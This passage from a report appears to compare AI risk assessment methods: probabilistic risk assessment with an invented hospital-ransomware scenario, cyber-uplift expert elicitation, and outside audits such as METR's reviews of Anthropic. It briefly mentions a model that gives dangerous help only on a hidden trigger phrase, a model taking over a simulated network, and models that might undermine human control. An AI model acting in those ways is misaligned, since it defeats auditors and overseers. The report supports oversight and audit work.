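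### CARMA's procedure, with an invented example

In CARMA's version of PRA, assessors first record which version of the system they are assessing, what access they have, which safeguards they assume and what period the estimates cover. They also choose how deep to go, from a quick pass over groups of features to a detailed study of individual features and how they interact.

The assessors then write scenarios for one aspect of the system at a time. In an invented scenario for a model's knowledge of software, a criminal group uses the model to break into a company whose software manages patient records at 200 hospitals, and locks all the records for two weeks.

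Next, they trace the pathway from the model to the harm. They work forwards by asking what the group could do once it controlled the supplier's software updates, and backwards from patients' deaths by asking what else would have to go wrong, such as hospitals having no paper backups. CARMA lists 26 ways that harm can arise, spread or grow. One is correlation, which applies here because all 200 hospitals depend on the same supplier and would fail together.

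The assessors then place the outcome in one of six severity bands, which CARMA defines for several kinds of harm, including deaths and financial damage.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | CARMA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
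| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The $40 billion is probably an error for $400 billion, since the levels on either side use a ratio of $10 million in damage per death. If the hospital attack would cause 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, it belongs in level 2.

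Likelihood is also divided into bands, most of which cover a factor of ten. The assessors choose a band by splitting the pathway into steps and estimating the chance of each step given the ones before it. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A group gets useful help from the model and attacks such a supplier this year | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| It gains control of the supplier's updates | 20% | 6% to 60% |
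| It locks the hospitals' records before anyone stops it | 10% | 3% to 30% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.002, or 1 in 500. CARMA's matrix converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and this scenario gets a 4.

The assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and what would change the estimate. For instance, they might note that the first step assumes nobody has stolen the model's weights. If assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The team then keeps the highest estimate that someone can justify.

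Finally, the workbook produces the report card, which gives each group of features its highest risk level so that many mild scenarios can't hide a severe one in an average. However, the highest of many uncertain estimates is often one that somebody set too high, so a team that writes more scenarios will tend to report more risk. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so readers can check whether a high risk level comes from one scenario or many.

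### How uncertainty multiplies

In the hospital example, each of the three steps has a tenfold range. The chance of the attack is about 1 in 18,500 if all three true values are at the bottom of their ranges, and about 1 in 18 if they are all at the top. Together, the three ranges make the overall probability uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, and the risk level could be anywhere from 2 to 5.

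If the assessors' errors are independent, the true values are unlikely to sit at the same end of all three ranges. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the whole pathway then spans a factor of about 54, from roughly 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 80. But the errors may well be linked, which would widen the range again, because assessors who overrate the model's hacking skill will probably overestimate both the first and second steps.

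CARMA's likelihood bands are narrower than either range, so a risk level of 4 can look more certain than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues list formal error bars as a subject for future research. Risks at the same level can still differ in expected harm. A disaster with 40,000 deaths and a 1 in 50,000 chance also gets a 4, although its expected death toll is eight times that of the hospital attack. Someone deciding between the two risks would need to look at the scenarios behind the levels.

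### Turning test results into probabilities

Assessors seldom have accident records to help them estimate the probability of each step. They can use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists, which US nuclear regulators also use. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried it on one step of a cyberattack. They asked whether a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would manage to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

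The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one that a model could solve, then estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. Each expert made a private estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

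The experts thought the criminals' chance would rise to 30–35% with the leading models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. On a puzzle that had taken the fastest humans about four hours, after Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, the three people left in one group settled on 55% to 60%, and the two left in the other both chose 33%. The first group thought a capable model would make a big difference to criminals with limited technical skill, while the second thought the puzzles were too tidy to resemble real malware work.

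Five people's estimates can't settle the right number, but the exercise showed that they disagreed about what the same information about the model meant for a real attack. More puzzles would not resolve this disagreement, but an uplift study with a realistic task might.

Murray's group at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, later extended the method to whole attacks. The newer version estimates four quantities:

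annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two quantities are exposure and the last is severity. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of combinations of plausible values and calculates the damage for each, producing a range of possible annual losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out some links between the quantities. For example, more criminals might attack if success became more likely, in which case the simulation would underestimate the total.

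To check whether expert reviewers were paying attention, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with the written reasons. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of them. Depending on the attack, the increase came from more attackers, more frequent attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage per success.

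Nine experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the attacks. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Evaluations mostly provide evidence about the chance of success, so even much better tests of hacking skill would leave the largest uncertainties in place. Insurance records and surveys of criminal activity might reduce them more.

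Elicitation is also slow, as experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single type of attack, so SaferAI also asked language models to play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted smaller increases in attackers, attempts and damage. They were also more confident than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. Using the models' estimates would narrow the final range without adding knowledge about real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

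### The record in nuclear power and spaceflight

PRA has a long track record in other industries. Nuclear analysts use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, so that engineers can add protection where it matters most. The first major nuclear PRA, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, drew attention to small leaks and operator errors when designers worried mostly about large pipes breaking. Four years later, a stuck valve and operator errors caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

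The study's overall estimates were less successful. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, and the US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident.

In the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators at the same time, so the backups failed together, as Anthropic's filters and logs did. A calculation that assumed the generators would fail independently would have been useless for predicting the effect of a flood, even if it was correct for mechanical faults.

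According to NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of success that it discouraged the agency from using such numbers until after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

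NASA then returned to PRA, and a 1995 study estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 145 per flight. This estimate is much closer to the shuttle's final record than the managers' figure, though two losses are too few to test it properly.

These cases suggest that PRA is better at finding weak points and ruling out absurd estimates than at producing an exact total. Regulators in some industries still set numerical limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, which requires that failures severe enough to prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or more than 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft makers can support such a claim with test data on individual parts, which AI developers don't have.

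### Are the numbers only guesses?

One objection to PRA for AI is that nobody has any basis for these probabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* attributes another to Dobbe: AI failures often come from interactions between people and systems, while PRA suits random faults in separate parts. The reviewers reply that nuclear plants and aircraft also depend on people and organisations. Engineers there treat PRA as approximate, use it to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, and add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. This reply answers Dobbe better than it answers the first objection, because nuclear analysts have a basis for some of their probabilities, such as how often pumps fail, even when they can't predict how operators will behave.

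The best answer to the first objection is that people will guess anyway, and a visible guess is easier to criticise. Because the managers gave a number, Feynman could show that their estimate was absurd. This would have been much harder if they had said only that an accident was very unlikely. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. If assessors predict that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and the losses then barely change, they have good reason to revise their model, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction of a "significant" increase.

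Probabilistic risk assessment works well for common harms and for the individual steps of a pathway to harm. For example, a company can measure how often its filter fails and compare the result with the assessors' estimate. The method works badly for the total probability of a rare catastrophe, because decades without one would be consistent with estimates that differ a hundredfold. A guess can also seem more reliable than it is when expressed as a number, particularly if a decision-maker sees only the report card.

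Verbal risk ratings also rely on guesses about probability. When Anthropic's senior staff disagreed over whether a risk was "very low" or "low", a published probability range and an estimate for each step leading to harm would have let outsiders identify the disputed step and look for evidence on it.

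## Objectivity, independence and audits

Outsiders can challenge a company's risk estimate only if they can see the evidence behind it, and much of the evidence about an advanced AI model is private. Some companies now let outside reviewers examine their records and publish a verdict. How far the public should trust that verdict depends on how much of it is personal judgement, whether the reviewers have a stake in the result, and how much of the evidence they could see.

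### Objectivity, independence and access

An assessment is objective if it leaves little room for personal judgement, so that two competent people following the same procedure would get the same result. Reviewers are independent if they have nothing to gain or lose from the result, and they have good access if they can get the information they need. An assessment can have any one of these qualities without the other two, as these invented examples show.

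| Example | Objective | Independent | Good access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that resells a company's model runs an automatically scored benchmark on the public version | Yes | No | No |
| A university researcher with no ties to the company tries the public chatbot and writes an opinion of its dangers | No | Yes | No |
| The company's safety staff read internal records and debate whether the model has crossed a threshold | No | No | Yes |

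If outsiders rather than the safety staff read the same records, the review would be independent, but the verdict would still depend on judgement.

The CARMA table has a column for objectivity but none for independence or access. CARMA calls benchmarks objective on its project page, but in the table it rates only those with some private test items, which developers can't train on, as high on objectivity.

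A high rating is generous even for benchmarks with private items, because choosing a scorer still involves judgement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different scorers labelled between 12% and 97% of the same answers unsafe. A company that could pick its scorer after seeing the results could therefore influence them substantially, even if the prompts were secret.

### How an audit proceeds

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking by a third party, with deep and secure access to private information. The auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks at least 98% of requests for hacking help on all its services. An audit of this claim might go as follows:

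1. **Claim or standard.** The auditor starts with a statement that could turn out to be false. "Our filter is strong" is too vague.
2. **Scope.** The auditor and the company agree on the services, models and dates to examine. An audit limited to the public chatbot would miss a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the weapons filters were off for months.
3. **Access.** The company provides test accounts, the filter's records and staff to interview.
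4. **Evidence.** The auditor sends harmful requests and looks for services where the filter never ran. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.
5. **Finding.** The auditor concludes that the filter blocks 96% of requests on the chatbot and doesn't run at all on one partner's service. The company can correct factual errors but shouldn't be able to change the conclusion.
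6. **Publication.** The company's board gets the full report, and the public gets a version without sensitive details. The report gives the conditions under which the finding expires, such as a major update to the filter.

For the most serious risks, auditors may have no clear claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so an auditor told that this risk is "very low" has to decide what that means before checking it.

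### Which types of audit exist

Narrow audits are common outside advanced AI. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Any two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, so the audit is highly objective. But the ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates or protects their data.

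Some reviews of advanced models before release are also narrow. METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Such a review can catch an implausible claim, but it depends heavily on the company's own figures.

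Deep bespoke audits are starting to appear. METR's study of research automation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 fits CARMA's description of them well, because specialists spent months on one risk.

Scalable audits are still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe some of the components, including automatic monitoring that would detect when a system change made an earlier finding out of date. AI tools could also summarise records too sensitive for auditors to read. No one has shown that these components would together provide a trustworthy audit of a highly capable system. CARMA rates scalable audits highly on detail and as a proxy for safety, but these ratings are predictions, unlike its ratings for narrow audits, which are already done in practice.

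### Why access to inputs and outputs is not enough

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. White-box access would let them examine the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access would give them documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

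Suppose a model gives dangerous help only when a request contains a certain odd phrase. An auditor who can only send requests could try a million without finding the phrase. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to search for requests that produce one. This auditor can also train the model further to check whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide.

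White-box access also makes it easier to study parts of a system separately. From the outside, an auditor often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief won't have to run the filter. Internal documents, such as engineers' notes about a weakness, help auditors decide where to look.

The main objection to giving auditors access to a model's weights is that each person with access is another way the weights could be stolen. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or use software that runs their tests without handing over the weights, with legal penalties for leaks.

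Their argument applies mostly to claims that a model is safe. To show that a model is dangerous, an auditor may need only its outputs, as when AISI watched GPT-6.2 Astra take over a simulated network. Tools for reading a model's internal calculations are also still unreliable. The weights are little help for some questions, such as whether AI is speeding up a company's research, for which an auditor needs the company's records more than the model.

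### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ in how much auditors have to accept without checking.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
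| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Below the top level, an auditor can't be sure that the company has disclosed everything important. Companies can also leave things out by accident. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in its own search for cybersecurity incidents, and an auditor who relied on that search would have missed them too.

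The scale makes it harder for a company to present a two-week check as a full inspection. But the level describes only the audit, so a company could receive a damning AAL-2 report and still advertise that it had undergone an AAL-2 audit. Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would probably gain work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to want people outside the field to help set the standards, though it doesn't make the levels wrong.

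### METR's review of research automation at Anthropic

METR has reviewed the section of two Anthropic Risk Reports on whether AI could automate research and development. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR criticized a survey of how staff used the models because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

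METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Someone who read only METR's verdict would have missed its most useful finding, that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion by an inadequate argument.

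For the August report, METR had far more access. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR also read a private version of the report. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

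In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR's own figure of 1.97 came from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

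METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure the factor that precisely. For instance, if effective compute grew 81-fold, raising the estimate of normal growth from 9-fold to 9.3-fold would lower the factor from 2 to 1.97, so an error of about 3% in that estimate would determine whether the result met the threshold.

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. The disagreement about the threshold matters because readers of the public report would have thought it was still some way off. On November 10, five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it based this partly on what it expected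 from future models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the review. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

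The team also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but called this estimate subjective. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. So even with excellent access, the central findings depended on judgement, and a second team with the same records might well have reached different ones. The public mostly saw a simpler result, such as the summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which gives the pace as twice last year's, without the range.

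### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November publications. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing the acceleration, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

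Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. The threat under review is that AI research will go too fast, and publishing ways to speed it up could make that worse. But the same reason could justify hiding evidence that embarrassed the company, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know they haven't seen the strongest evidence, which is much better than assuming they have.

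The terms of METR's reviews changed a great deal within a few months.

| METR's review | What METR used | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's research abilities (September) | Mostly Anthropic's answers and figures, with some tests | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment section of the August report (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
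| Automated R&D section of the August report (November) | A private version of the report, internal data and interviews | Could redact it, while METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |

Anthropic had strong powers over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, including a veto, but did not use them. The reviewers made small wording changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions. An unused veto still weakens a review, because reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure it is published. The November terms gave METR more information and more freedom to state its conclusions, but the public saw less of the evidence.

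CARMA gives all three types of audit a medium rating for objectivity. New York's bias audits deserve a higher rating, because their main result is calculated by dividing one number by another. METR's study deserves a lower one, although it was much more informative about a serious risk. Deep audits are most useful when no simple test can answer the question, which is also when auditors have to use the most judgement.

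### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, talk directly to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. An ordinary auditor who arrives after training has to reconstruct much of this from records.

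Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first partner. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has Anthropic equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require it to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and has held early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

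Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the evaluator Anthropic is funding, does not easily meet that standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. It also acknowledges there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

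### What the law requires

These arrangements go beyond what the main laws on advanced AI require. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require them to use any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

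The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to examine a model. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer searches properly and can't find anyone suitable. The second exception could matter for some time, because few organisations have the necessary skills.

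Neither law gives auditors a general right to see the kind of private records that METR saw. For comparison, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Several AI companies have promised more than the AI laws require. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, the companies still choose which ones to work with and on what terms.

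### Can a company choose its own critics?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, which a bank can't do to its regulator. This criticism is correct, so METR can inform the public but can't make Anthropic do anything. The staffing complaint is probably right too, because six people can follow only a fraction of the decisions in a company of Anthropic's size.

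A company that chooses its reviewers can also get a favourable result without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the true acceleration factor is 2, and competent reviewers' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a company could predict the views of five such reviewers and hired the one with the lowest estimate, the published figure would average about 1.65. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from choosing reviewers this way. They also propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms.

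METR sharply criticised the February report and disputed a central statement in the August one, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic chose it for its leniency. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so the autumn result did not simply confirm what its staff already believed.

The narrow scope of these reviews is a bigger weakness. METR's November review covered automated R&D, and Jurkovic and colleagues covered misalignment. Neither was likely to reveal that weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms, because that was in a different part of the report. Readers can easily mistake a favourable review of one section for approval of the whole company, especially when they see it in a headline.

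Reviewers and companies can also share blind spots. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned with AI risk. Such ties don't necessarily make reviewers lenient, but people who have read the same work and worry about the same dangers tend to overlook the same things, even when they disagree strongly about others.

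Accenture has nearly the opposite problem. Its experience with ordinary businesses may help it see different risks, but it has much more money at stake. Anthropic could make some use of this difference by giving both teams the same private records and asking each for a written verdict before it sees the other's.

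## What a side-by-side rating can establish

Someone deciding how to assess a new model could look at the CARMA table, see seven high ratings in the row for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and conclude that PRA should replace the other methods. CARMA doesn't go that far, and recommends using several approaches. But the table makes this conclusion tempting. It depends on four premises:

1. The methods are rivals, so a developer has to choose between them.
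2. The nine criteria cover everything that matters, and each measures something different.
3. The ratings are accurate.
4. Adding up the ratings gives a fair overall verdict.

### Methods with different jobs

If a developer cancelled its evaluations and spent the money on PRA, the assessors would lose evidence they need for their estimates. In the invented hospital attack, they had to estimate the chance that criminals using the model would gain control of a supplier's software updates. Without tests of the model's hacking skill, they would have little basis for their figure of 20%.

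Most of the methods depend on one another. Tests supply the evidence for safety cases and for decisions under responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and auditors check the process. A low rating may therefore mean only that a method serves a different purpose. For example, CARMA rates evaluations low for threat surface guidance, but a team testing a model's hacking skill has already chosen which threat to study.

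Wisakanto and colleagues also see the methods as complementary, and consider their PRA framework most valuable alongside safety cases, red teaming and qualitative scenario planning. Because PRA relies on other methods' results, the ratings it receives are harder to interpret. CARMA rates PRA high as a proxy for safety and evaluations medium, but a PRA that relies on poor evaluations may be no better a proxy than they are.

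The methods compete for time and money, especially at a small company. PRA and safety cases come closest to being alternatives to each other, since both combine many pieces of evidence into an overall judgement about risk.

Methods can be compared without ranking them. For example, a table in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists the strengths, limitations and possible uses of 11 methods, including probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). One method compares the weapons each side would have left after a surprise attack. It can help planners choose between force structures, but it leaves out most of the other reasons a war might start. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the choice of method depends on the decision, the available information and the form in which decision-makers want the results.

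### Missing and overlapping criteria

The CARMA table has no columns for cost, speed or enforceability. Cost and speed would probably count against PRA, since CARMA warns on its project page that a thorough PRA may be difficult for small organisations or fast development cycles. Speed matters because an assessment finished before a release can be more useful than a slightly better one finished afterwards.

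Rating the methods on enforceability would favour RSPs because, unlike benchmark scores, they contain commitments that a developer can violate. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

Some of the existing criteria also overlap. Coverage, threat surface guidance, guidance by system property and support for prospective analysis all concern how well a method helps assessors find risks, including early signs of future ones. The four criteria differ, but a method designed for systematic search will tend to do well on all of them. Counting them separately gives that strength four times the weight of a criterion such as attention to severity.

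The results below show how much this matters. The first column of scores adds up each method's ratings, with 3 points for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. The second counts the four overlapping criteria as one by using their average.

| Assessment method | Nine criteria | Four criteria averaged into one |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | 24 | 15 |
| Safety cases | 19 | 12.25 |
| Scalable (AGI) safety audits | 19 | 13.75 |
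| Deep bespoke audits | 16 | 13 |
| Evaluations | 15 | 12 |
| Benchmarks with a private holdout | 15 | 10.5 |
| Responsible scaling policies | 13 | 8.5 |
| Benchmarks without a holdout | 13 | 8.5 |
| Typical narrow audits | 11 | 8 |

PRA stays first, but its lead over safety cases falls from 5 points to 2.75, and deep audits overtake safety cases. Half of PRA's 24 points come from the four overlapping criteria, compared with a quarter of deep audits' 16.

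Whether the order changes depends on which criteria someone merges. Prospective analysis is the least obvious member of the group. If it keeps its own column and only the other three are averaged, safety cases stay ahead of deep audits, 15 to 14. The table can't show which of these two methods is better, because their order depends on how someone groups the criteria, and that choice has nothing to do with either method.

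### Why the totals are doubtful

Even with a perfect set of criteria, adding the ratings would be questionable, because high, medium and low are ranks. They order methods on one criterion but don't show how far apart the methods are. The step from low to medium could be much larger or much smaller than the step from medium to high.

Safety cases and scalable audits tie at 19 only because the ratings are scored in equal steps. If a high rating were worth 5 points instead of 3, safety cases would lead 25 to 23. If a medium rating were worth 2.5 points instead of 2, scalable audits would lead 22 to 21. CARMA's definitions give no reason to prefer either set of numbers. The tie is also odd because scalable audits are still mostly a proposal, while engineers have used safety cases for about 60 years.

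A total score also lets a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another, which may make no sense. If an assessment misses the most dangerous hazard, more detail about the others doesn't make up for it.

PRA's first place is fairly robust to changes in the weights. Other methods score higher than PRA on only two criteria, detail and objectivity. With the 3-2-1 scale, another method would overtake PRA only if those two criteria each had more than 3.5 times the weight of every other criterion.

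CARMA rates PRA at least as high as safety cases on every criterion, and higher on four: coverage, robustness to mitigation failure and the two kinds of guidance. Safety cases therefore can't score higher than PRA overall, whatever weights the criteria get and whatever points the ratings get, as long as a higher rating gets more points. The same is true of RSPs. Every other method in the table is rated higher than PRA on at least one criterion, so whether someone prefers PRA to those methods depends on which criteria they care about.

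This result still depends on the accuracy of the ratings. PRA and safety cases tie on the other five criteria, so changing a single rating could give safety cases an advantage. For example, CARMA rates both methods high as a proxy for safety. If a trial showed that PRA deserved only a medium rating, PRA would rate below safety cases on that criterion.

### Ratings and documented scores

Wisakanto and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of the other methods in their text, but they don't give a reason for each of the table's 81 ratings. For example, they don't explain why safety cases get a low rating for robustness, so a reader who thinks the rating should be higher has no reasoning to dispute.

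The study of company safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, which found many gaps in how companies look for risks, is an example of fuller documentation. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, producing 780 scores. Each score runs from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the subject) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The explanations total more than 100,000 words. One researcher first scored three of the four areas, and a second scored the fourth, governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

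The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on each criterion would score 54%. Companies lacked many commitments that others had already made, so an unrealistic standard can't be the only reason for the low scores.

Publishing the separate scores lets readers reweight them and test the ranking. The total gives equal weight to risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, mainly because it scores 49% on governance and OpenAI scores 35%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. CARMA's readers can also reweight its table, but they can't check where the ratings came from.

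Documentation doesn't make the scores objective, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might score the same passage differently. Companies also don't always do what they promise. For instance, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scores can go out of date quickly, too. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

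Like CARMA, the scorers also had a stake in the subject. They work at SaferAI and took their criteria from a risk management framework that three of them had helped to write. SaferAI had also helped the technology company G42 with its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this work, and sceptical readers can see the reasons for each of G42's scores.

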